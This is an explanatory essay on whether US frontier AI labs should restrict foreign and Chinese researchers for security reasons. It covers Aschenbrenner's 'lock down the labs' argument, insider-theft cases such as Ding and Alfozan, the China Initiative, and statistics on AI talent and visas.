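# Foreign nationals and Chinese researchers at US frontier AI labs: security versus talent

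## What "Situational Awareness" argued about security and lab staff

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable AI models. Many of their researchers in the United States are not US citizens, and people from China form one of the largest groups. Some American officials and researchers think that employing them could give the Chinese state access to the labs' work. Others think the United States would lose its lead in AI without them.

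A foreign state might want a lab's model weights and its algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models, which a researcher can carry out of the building in her head. The risk that someone with authorised access steals or leaks either one is called insider threat. The usual defence is personnel vetting, which means checking an employee's background, contacts and finances before and during sensitive work.

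Several labels are easy to mix up. A foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen, whatever their visa or residence status. Export law uses a narrower term, "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents (green-card holders) and people with refugee status or asylum. "Foreign-born" refers only to birthplace. In studies of AI talent, "Chinese-origin" describes someone who took a first degree at a university in China. So a researcher born and educated in Beijing who now holds a green card is a foreign national but not a foreign person. If she becomes a US citizen, she is neither, though she remains foreign-born and Chinese-origin.

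### The argument for locking down the labs

Situational Awareness, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, makes the best-known case that the labs are an easy target. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, a researcher, that spring after about a year there. The essays predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by around 2027. They went viral, and he then started a hedge fund based on their thesis, as Fortune (2025) reported.

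"Situational Awareness" argues in its security chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", that labs need to protect their research secrets before their model weights. In its view, it hardly mattered in 2024 if China stole the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, because they would do China little good without the methods used to train it. Weights become the most valuable thing to steal once a model can do AI research by itself, since a thief could set copies of it to work on the next model. But labs devise the methods for such a model years before they train it.

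He estimates that better methods improve training efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2 times. Two years of progress that nobody else shares would then give a lab the same advantage as a computing cluster ten times larger, and four years the same as one a hundred times larger. He reckons that US export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, so one year of leaked methods would offset the controls. These comparisons assume that Chinese labs do not find the same methods on their own.

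In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or separation between teams. He still thinks labs can protect these secrets, because only dozens of people at a given lab need the key details of a given breakthrough. The lab can vet those people, isolate their work and monitor them closely. "Dozens" is his own guess for a single breakthrough, so the total for a whole lab would be larger. He takes encouragement from quantitative trading firms, where an employee could give away the firm's edge in an hour's conversation, yet the edge often lasts for years.

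For now, "Situational Awareness" recommends little more than the security practices of a secretive hedge fund. It predicts that as China puts its full intelligence effort into AI, only a government could keep China out of the labs. At that stage it calls for security clearances, "extreme" vetting, integrity tests, constant monitoring, work inside the sealed rooms that intelligence agencies use, and less freedom for staff to leave.

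Aschenbrenner answers the objection that these measures would slow research by arguing that keeping an edge at 90% speed is better than keeping none of it at full speed. A single lab that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose ground to its competitors, but the country gains if every lab accepts it. That gain depends heavily on how much leaks. Leaving aside what Chinese labs discover for themselves, the remaining edge is roughly research speed multiplied by the share of discoveries that stay secret. Aschenbrenner compares 0.9 × 1 with 1 × 0. If everything would leak without the rules, fully secret research is better at any speed above zero. But if labs already keep 70% of their discoveries secret and the rules would raise that to 80%, the rules help only if research keeps more than 87.5% of its speed. His 10% also illustrates friction among existing staff and does not cover the loss of staff who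 fail to get a clearance.

### What he says about foreign staff

The security chapter of "Situational Awareness" does not ask labs to dismiss foreign nationals or stop hiring them. Most of the ways it describes for secrets to leave a lab, including hacking, bribery, loose talk at parties and a $100 million job offer, could involve a thief of any nationality. It cites the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI files from Google. It also repeats a story that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper to offer them a senior post, but it does not use either case to argue for restricting staff by nationality.

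Aschenbrenner's later chapters, if anything, favour foreign talent. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts a government-led AGI programme by 2027 or 2028 and wants it to include Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies, partly for the talent they would add. He came from Germany to study at Columbia University at 15. In a June 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who came from India as a child, told him that his green card had arrived only months before he would have lost his place in the queue at 21. Aschenbrenner called it "incredibly tragic" that the system worked so badly. Earlier in the interview, he said that China threatens people's families to get intelligence, which others have since made the central point of a case about Chinese nationals.

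The clearances he asks for would exclude most foreign nationals even without a ban. Executive Order 12968, which has governed access to classified information since 1995, reserves ordinary clearances for US citizens, so a green card is not enough. An agency may grant limited access to a non-citizen with special expertise, but only if investigators can examine the last ten years of that person's life, and only to information that the US government would release to the person's own country. A British researcher might qualify for this access, but a Chinese one almost certainly would not. Naturalised citizens of any origin could apply for ordinary clearances. Unless the government wrote new rules for AI, a lab that adopted the later-stage measures could no longer use much of its foreign staff on its most sensitive work, though the hedge-fund measures would not have this effect.

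### The warning at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner had first made the argument inside OpenAI. He told Patel that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft, and showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. He says the company then gave him a formal warning, and someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

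The main reason OpenAI gave for firing him the next year was a leak. He had shared a planning document on safety and security with three outside researchers, which he says was normal practice at OpenAI at the time. But he says the company also told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier warning.

OpenAI denies this. Its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to PYMNTS's *Hacker Stole Details of OpenAI's Tech*. In another part of her reply, printed by The Blaze, she rejected his description of OpenAI's security, including of "this incident", which she said the company had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined.

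Accounts of the security incident conflict. The incident then in the news dated from early 2023, when a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed their technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), and the company did not suspect a foreign government. Fortune (2024) presented that breach as the prompt for the memo. If Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI only after the breach, it cannot be the incident that came a few weeks after the memo he wrote as an employee. According to a footnote to Patel's transcript, an item once linked there was also not the incident he meant. There were probably two incidents, and almost nothing is public about the second. Aschenbrenner and the company give conflicting accounts of his firing, and he is the only source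 for the human resources remark.

### The forecast of a leak by June 2026

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that within 12 to 24 months, American labs would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI and promptly leak them to China. That period has ended, and it is unclear from the public record whether he was right.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, states most bluntly that the labs are leaking. It says every US frontier lab is "almost certainly" penetrated and advises readers to assume that Beijing already knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, but their sources for these claims are unnamed former officials and lab insiders, so outsiders can't check what they said.

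Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more guarded when he testified to a congressional commission two months before the window closed. He took no position on how much of China's progress came from theft. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, described Chinese programmes that tempt or coerce researchers into moving to China, and smuggled chips worth billions of dollars. He also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet all accuse China of distillation, which means training a copy on another model's outputs. Distillers use the product much as a customer would, so they need nobody inside the lab.

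He did put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. Aschenbrenner had expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, so a six-month gap looks more like the outcome he warned of. But the gap could also be that small because Chinese researchers had the ideas themselves. Patel asked Aschenbrenner why China couldn't work out the next step if it was some form of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success). "I don't know," Aschenbrenner began, and then told a story about the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi withheld measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, so they had nothing to check their result against and spent the war working on heavy water instead.

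A secret is worth that much only to a rival that has made a mistake and cannot find it. Chinese AI labs since 2024 do not fit that description well. Harris and Harris themselves credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with combining three conceptually simple techniques to improve efficiency more than tenfold, and DeepSeek published those techniques. In January 2025 it released R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and published that method too. OpenAI had previewed its first model of that kind four months earlier. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling its models, so R1 does not clearly prove that DeepSeek made this progress independently. Still, the expectation that China would be stuck without stolen breakthroughs has held up poorly. The forecast of a leak remains unproven and is hard to test, because a successful theft may leave no public trace.

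### The case about Chinese nationals in particular

Harris and Harris are far more specific than Aschenbrenner about who the insiders might be. They write that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, targets ethnic Chinese people through relatives and property in China. Intelligence professionals told them that the pressure starts with a relative's healthcare or career and can escalate to confiscated assets, relatives in prison or physical intimidation in the United States. They also repeat a secondhand story about students rather than lab staff. A former senior official told them that a power cut at Berkeley sent Chinese students in one dormitory into a panic, because they had to check in at set times and feared for their families if they missed a check-in.

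This pressure is a serious problem for any employer, because it can turn a loyal person who passed every check when hired. But it depends on family and money, and only loosely on citizenship. Harris and Harris themselves say that it extends to some US citizens of Chinese origin. A bar on Chinese nationals would miss a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai, and it would exclude a dissident with no one left in China to threaten.

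They do not recommend a ban either. They call Chinese researchers invaluable to American technology and propose to "vet, clear, and hire" foreign talent, with detailed questions about where relatives live, continuous monitoring and a better clearance process. They would also aggressively expand Limited Access Authorization, the existing route for non-citizens. For Chinese nationals, this would require changing the rule on what the US government may release to the holder's country, as well as adding places. They acknowledge that some of the most capable people may be compromised, so tighter security means fewer capable staff. Lohn favors recruitment. He told the commission that American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped China's own talent drive, and he urged Congress to attract and keep such people through visas and a more welcoming climate.

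Advocates of a nationality rule often point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask them for help. Legal scholars dispute how far this reaches. The broad reading is that every Chinese citizen, anywhere, has a standing duty to hand over what Beijing wants. The narrower reading is that the articles are general statements of principle that don't mention citizens living abroad, and that another article requires the agencies to respect individual rights. The dispute may matter less than it seems for a lab in San Francisco, because a Chinese court cannot enforce the duty there and officials willing to pressure someone's relatives can do so without a statute. The text of the law also doesn't show how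 often officials try this.

Eleven Republican senators went further in January 2026, arguing that even proper vetting is not enough. In a letter published in Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), they asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from the department's seventeen national laboratories, which are central to a federal AI programme called the Genesis Mission. By their count, the department approved access for about 3,200 Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2024, excluding permanent residents. The request does not cover private companies. In late June, Senator Mike Lee and Cotton wrote again to complain that the access continued. In *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), they blamed Democrats for stalling their bill on the subject, the GATE Act, in committee.

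The senators first argue that the department's counterintelligence office cannot keep up with the numbers. That supports vetting fewer people more thoroughly, much as Aschenbrenner proposes for the dozens of people he has in mind. The 3,200 approvals cover access to sites as well as to information and technology, and about 1,900 short-term visits by Chinese nationals took place in fiscal 2025, according to the June letter, so many of these people may never come near sensitive work. The senators add that China hides people's ties to the Communist Party, so checks will probably miss them. Some checks no doubt will, which is a reason to monitor what people do with their access as well as checking where they come from.

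The senators' last argument, that Beijing can compel even a scientist who has no ties to it, is the hardest to answer. No background check can rule this out, so an employer can only limit how much any one person could hand over and monitor for information leaving. A ban would do more to reduce the risk from the people it covers, but it would do nothing about citizens under the same pressure. The senators cite no theft from a national laboratory in their January letter, so it can't be used to judge how often the existing safeguards fail.

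## Employees accused of taking AI secrets

Prosecutors and employers have accused several engineers at private AI companies of taking secrets. The best-documented cases are those of Linwei Ding at Google, Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI and Xuechen Li at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Of the three, a jury has convicted only Ding.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying thousands of pages of confidential documents to a personal account. They covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Prosecutors called these the "building blocks" of the data centres where Google trains and runs large models, according to The Post Millennial's *Chinese national arrested for allegedly stealing AI-related trade secrets from Google*.

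So he took no model weights, and little about the training methods that Aschenbrenner wants labs to protect first. The documents could still help a Chinese company that is short of good chips. William Hannas, an analyst of Chinese technology at Georgetown University, said in GZERO Media's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google's trade secrets* that export controls push China to find other ways to get what it needs.

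Ding apparently meant to use the documents himself. While still working at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He also applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government, promising to help China build computing infrastructure to an international standard. That application helped prosecutors add charges of economic espionage, which require proof that a thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The charges describe him building a business and show no sign of the family pressure that worries Harris and Harris.

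Google's investigators first noticed him uploading files in December 2023, about nineteen months after he began. He told them he only wanted a record of his own work. Later that month, Google learned that he had pitched his start-up to investors in Beijing. It then searched further back and found his earlier uploads.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15 years in prison, and seven counts of trade-secret theft, each carrying up to 10. His lawyers had argued that the documents were hardly secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected that defence, but it is a fair criticism of how Google protected the documents.

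### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan would have passed most background checks. A Saudi citizen, he studied at MIT, worked at Meta and got a green card. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reported that he had lived in the United States for more than a decade when OpenAI gave him a mid-level job. He started as an engineer in July 2025, and the FBI arrested him on October 9, 2026.

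On September 30, an OpenAI team that sweeps offices for bugs found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room where executives discuss research and strategy. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the recorder was installed around September 28. OpenAI used its own models to examine the device and work out who had planted it.

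According to the complaint, as summarised by Tucker (2026) in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, Alfozan had no permission to use that room, but cameras recorded him near it nearly a dozen times in September. The room itself had no camera until OpenAI installed one, which filmed him coming in and looking behind the television on October 5. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, called this a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI told her that it had restricted his access and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation.

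Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Its statement does not cover what people said aloud, which is all a microphone can pick up, and a research plan overheard in that room could easily be an algorithmic secret.

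Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many involved "what may be trade secrets", according to CNBC's reporting in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). If the device was installed on about September 28, it could not have made the recordings from earlier in the month.

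The evidence of Saudi contacts comes mainly from a detention memo that prosecutors filed in October. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes frequent WhatsApp messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI initiative in the kingdom. Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, when his parental leave was to start. After the arrest, according to the memo, a Saudi military official booked and paid for his family's flight out. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk.

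In November, Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, sought his client's release, arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrong to assume their investigation was over. Tse sided with Rizk on November 24. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He set a $1 million bond and required Alfozan to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

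Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke Alfozan's release, and a hearing was scheduled for December 3 (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). Rizk says his client has complied with every condition and is not a flight risk (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial should begin in January (Chinese news site 凤凰网, *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释*, 2026).

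The public evidence that he secretly recorded meetings is much stronger than the evidence that he spied for a state. The messages show that someone powerful in Riyadh wanted to hire him, but not that anyone asked him to make the recordings or received them. He may have been gathering material to take to a new job, much as Ding did, with no intelligence service directing him.

Suspicion of Saudi Arabia has a precedent in 2019, when prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with spying for the kingdom. One of them, Ali Alzabarah, allegedly looked up private information from more than 6,000 accounts, including that of a dissident close to the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi, according to Axios' *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on behalf of Saudi Arabia* (2019). Prosecutors believed he was already back in Saudi Arabia. The other, Ahmad Abouammo, is a US citizen, and a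 jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent.

### The argument over hiring

Alfozan's arrest revived an old dispute about whom technology companies should hire. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, argued again that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire wrote in a post that Silicon Valley had operated with "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". The Washington Post quoted the post, and Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) excerpted it. OpenAI had lobbied that spring for faster citizenship for foreign staff. After the arrest, its employees discussed on the company's Slack whether the Trump administration would press it to stop hiring foreign nationals.

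In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the Pentagon's conflict with the company.

Maguire has a point about naivety, at least at Google, where Ding copied files for a year before anyone noticed. The argument is weaker on citizenship, because a citizens-only rule would have kept out Alfozan but not Abouammo, and employees also take secrets to American companies.

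xAI made that accusation in August 2025, when it sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer who had helped train its Grok models. According to the complaint, he copied confidential files to a personal device around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. The company says he admitted taking files at a meeting where his own lawyer was present. A federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI's claims did not depend on his nationality or immigration status.

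xAI then sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get at its secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the first version of that complaint, with permission to file another, because xAI had described misconduct by its former employees and none by OpenAI itself.

xAI would lose about as much if its files went to a company in San Francisco as it would if they went to one in Shanghai. The destination matters much more to the US government, because a secret that moves between two American labs does not reduce the country's lead. Much of the knowledge that moves between American labs also does so legally. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers can change labs freely and take their general skills and experience with them, and it is hard to police the line between that experience and an algorithmic secret.

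### Why the cases give no rate

Ding's conviction shows that insiders do steal AI secrets, and the recordings on Alfozan's computer suggest that others try. These few cases can't show how common theft is, because nobody knows how many thefts go undetected. Ding pitched a rival company to investors while still employed, and a more careful thief would be harder to catch.

The known cases also depend on whom investigators choose to watch. For example, two groups of 1,000 employees might each include ten thieves. If investigators looked closely at half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they would catch about five thieves in the first and one in the second. The first group would then look five times as dangerous, even though both have the same number of thieves.

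Andrew Kim, a lawyer, found signs of such a skew in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), a study of cases under the Economic Espionage Act. The share of defendants with Chinese names rose from 17% before 2009 to 52% between 2009 and 2015. More Chinese theft could explain that rise, but it would not explain why prosecutors failed to prove espionage or any other serious crime against about one in five of the Chinese defendants, compared with about one in ten of those with Western names. That gap is what one would expect if prosecutors were bringing weaker cases against Chinese defendants, though the numbers are small and Kim had to infer ethnicity from names.

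### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The programme also sought to find "non-traditional collectors", the officials' term for researchers in laboratories and universities whom China used to gather technology.

Its successes included the case of Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who tried to recruit a GE Aviation engineer. In 2021 a jury convicted him of plotting to steal aviation secrets, including the company's jet-engine technology, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

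Many other cases had little to do with spying. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao counted 77 cases in all for MIT Technology Review in December 2021, and only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Of the 148 people charged, 130 were of Chinese heritage, and 40 had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. The other 108 had not all been cleared, because many cases were still open and many defendants were abroad, out of the courts' reach.

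The cases against academics were the least successful. Prosecutors often accused them of failing to disclose links to Chinese institutions, without alleging theft. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting researchers whom they had accused of hiding ties to China's military. That September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, after a jury failed to reach a verdict. An FBI agent had admitted at the trial to using false information about Hu. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT.

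The department ended the programme the next month. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had seen no sign of bias in its decisions. But he thought grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. The department kept prosecuting thefts that benefited China after the programme ended, and it indicted Ding two years later.

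*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, measured the effect with a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Some 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had received federal grants now avoided applying for them. The scientists who chose to answer may have been more worried than those who didn't.

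Publication records show a similar pattern. Xie and colleagues tracked the addresses on scientists' papers and estimated that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the Initiative began, with about two-thirds going to China. The pandemic and better-paid jobs in China probably account for some of this. But a programme meant to stop knowledge reaching China may have sent some of it there by driving out scientists who had stolen nothing. The studies covered academics, and staff at a well-paid private lab might react differently.

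### Controls that apply to everyone

Labs have meanwhile adopted defences that do not depend on nationality. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several that the Financial Times described in November 2026. OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from those open to visitors. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

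OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired people who used to do this work for the government. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and FBI veteran Aristedes Mahairas has run its corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it also uses strict personnel vetting and access controls.

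Anthropic wrote in a Securities and Exchange Commission filing before its November stock-market listing that people seeking jobs "under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. North Korea has placed many remote workers in American companies this way, often with stolen American identities. A rule that favours US citizens does not stop someone posing as one, so a lab has to verify that applicants are the people in their documents.

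The Ding and Alfozan cases suggest where such controls need to be stronger. Google needed to detect an employee copying thousands of pages as it happened. OpenAI's sweep found the recorder quickly, about two days after it was installed. But the executive room had no camera, and an unauthorized engineer could apparently walk in. A locked door and an access log would have helped regardless of the engineer's citizenship.

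Access restrictions and logs do less to protect secrets that employees remember. Sharing each secret with fewer people, as Aschenbrenner proposes, would help, but colleagues who cannot discuss their work may repeat each other's mistakes. Anthropic also warns in its filing that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join, so labs need to give staff a safe way to report threats.

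## How far US AI depends on foreign-born researchers, and what visa rules change

The harm from keeping foreign nationals out of the labs depends on how much of the research they do. Labs do not publish their staff numbers by citizenship, so both sides of the argument mostly rely on counts of people who write conference papers.

### MacroPolo's tracker

The best-known count is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which began at MacroPolo, a think tank inside the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Its researchers sampled authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and called them "top-tier" because NeurIPS accepted about a fifth of submissions. They looked up each author's first degree, graduate school and current employer, and treated the country of the first degree as the country of origin.

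The first edition covered 675 authors from the 2019 conference. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that US institutions employed nearly 60% of them, about six times China's share. Of those at US institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. Of the researchers educated in China, 56% were in the United States and 34% were still in China.

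China was the origin of 47% of the world's top-tier AI researchers by the 2022 edition of the Paulson Institute's data, up from 29%, according to its *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest* (2024). Researchers of American or Chinese origin made up 75% of those at US institutions, up from 58%. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, split that 75% into 38% Chinese and 37% American in *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* The share of all top-tier researchers working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%.

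Most top Chinese AI researchers who had already come to the United States stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in the 2019 sample. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. This does not contradict the 75% rise in departures of Chinese-born scientists that Xie and colleagues estimated, because departures can rise sharply from a low base while most people stay.

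The ten who left were unusually accomplished, which a head count doesn't show because it weights everyone equally. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large Chinese technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download.

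### Newer counts, and one to avoid

In September 2026, Damien Ma, who used to run MacroPolo, and Binyi Yang published a new count of top AI researchers in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* It showed that China now employed more of them than the United States. China's share rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46% to 34%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

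Ma and Yang tracked 10,280 authors from NeurIPS 2025. Nearly 60% had first degrees from China and 13% from the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Of the China-educated authors, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. The other 31% make up about 19% of all authors, so even if they all worked in the United States, they would be at most a little over half of the 34% who work there. The true share must be lower, since some of them work in Britain, Singapore and other countries.

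The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and found that 51% had started in China. The two counts of this conference differ by several points, perhaps because they use different rules for authors with missing records. Ma and Yang's American figure for 2022 is also higher than the Paulson Institute's 42%, so splicing the two series together would be a mistake. But both 2025 counts show a steep rise in China's share since 2019.

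Some of that rise may come from changes in who publishes. NeurIPS received 21,575 papers in 2025, up 38% in a year, and accepted 5,290, according to the business news site KrASIA. Frontier labs in the United States keep much of their best work unpublished, so a researcher who leaves Stanford for one of them may drop out of the data, while a researcher at a Chinese company that publishes its methods stays in.

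A site named archivemacropolo has a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* whose figures conflict with those above. It lists 38% of researchers at top conferences in 2024 as having first degrees from China, and 72% of China-educated researchers as working in the United States. The Paulson Institute had put China's share at 47% two years earlier. Version 3.0 also lists only 16% of China-educated researchers as working in China in 2019, while MacroPolo's own figure was 34%.

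The 38% and 72% figures both appear elsewhere with different meanings. The 38% matches the Chinese-origin share of researchers at US institutions in 2022. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) gives 72% as the share of elite AI researchers with first degrees from outside the United States. Someone may have mixed them up, though that is a guess. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* repeated both figures in July 2026 and credited MacroPolo. Unless someone can show where they came from, they are best ignored.

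### What is known about the labs

Conference authors don't represent lab staff well. Many are professors or students, and few work on the most secret projects. Where they earned their first degrees is also a weak indicator of their citizenship. The 27% and 38% figures include people who became Americans decades ago and leave out Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States, a weakness that MacroPolo (2019) acknowledged in an early version of the work.

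Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, came closest to giving a figure for a lab. She told a Capitol Hill event in April 2026 that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not US citizens, including Chinese nationals. According to a Washington Post report excerpted by Slashdot, she also said that just half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. She was making OpenAI's case for faster citizenship, so she had a reason to stress the company's need for foreign staff.

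Outsiders have tried to estimate the share of foreign-born researchers from lists of names. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, 凤凰网 reported. A leaked list suggested that half of the first recruits to Meta's Superintelligence Lab came from China. Neither figure gives a share for the industry, because the Meta team was a small group of highly paid stars and the GPT-5 credits cover far more kinds of work.

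Estimates for foreign-born researchers of all origins are higher. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. That group includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Non-citizens earned nearly half of AI-relevant doctorates from US universities, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

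### A slowdown compared with a loss of people

In 2019, Chinese-origin researchers were 27% of authors at US institutions. If a lab with the same share lost all of them and replaced nobody, it would work at 73% of its former speed, assuming that each did an average amount of work and that output is proportional to headcount. To do as well as under Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown, the lab would have to replace about 63% of the lost output.

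Greater secrecy could make up for lost speed. The table uses the same rough measure as before, speed multiplied by the share of discoveries kept secret. It shows what share a lab that already keeps 70% of its discoveries secret would need to keep secret after each change to break even.

| Change | Research speed | Secret share needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70% |
| 10% slowdown, nobody leaves | 90% | 78% |
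| All Chinese-origin researchers leave, half their output replaced | 86.5% | 81% |
| All leave, no replacement | 73% | 96% |
| All leave, no replacement, plus the 10% slowdown | 65.7% | More than 100% |

In the last case, even perfect secrecy would leave the lab worse off. With the 2022 share of 38%, the same would be true even without a slowdown. The third row is more realistic for a rule based on citizenship. It also applies to a lab where half of the Chinese-origin researchers are US citizens and stay, and which replaces none of the rest.

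The result depends most on the assumption about how output grows with headcount. If labs are short of computing power rather than people, losing researchers slows their work less. If output grew only with the cube root of headcount, losing 27% of researchers would slow the lab by 10%. The loss would be greater than the table shows if the people who left were leading projects or if they joined a competitor.

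In 2020, MacroPolo calculated the effects of an extreme version of that last possibility, in which every Chinese-origin student and researcher in the country had to go home. It found that the United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers and that its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. The lead would shrink so much because each researcher who moved would be both a loss for the United States and a gain for China. No one discussed so far has proposed anything so sweeping, and some of those researchers would surely go to Canada or Britain instead.

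### Visas and green cards

Visa rules mostly affect people who have not arrived yet or have not settled. A typical Chinese researcher comes on a student visa, moves to a work visa such as the H-1B, and then waits for a green card. The government has made each step harder or less certain.

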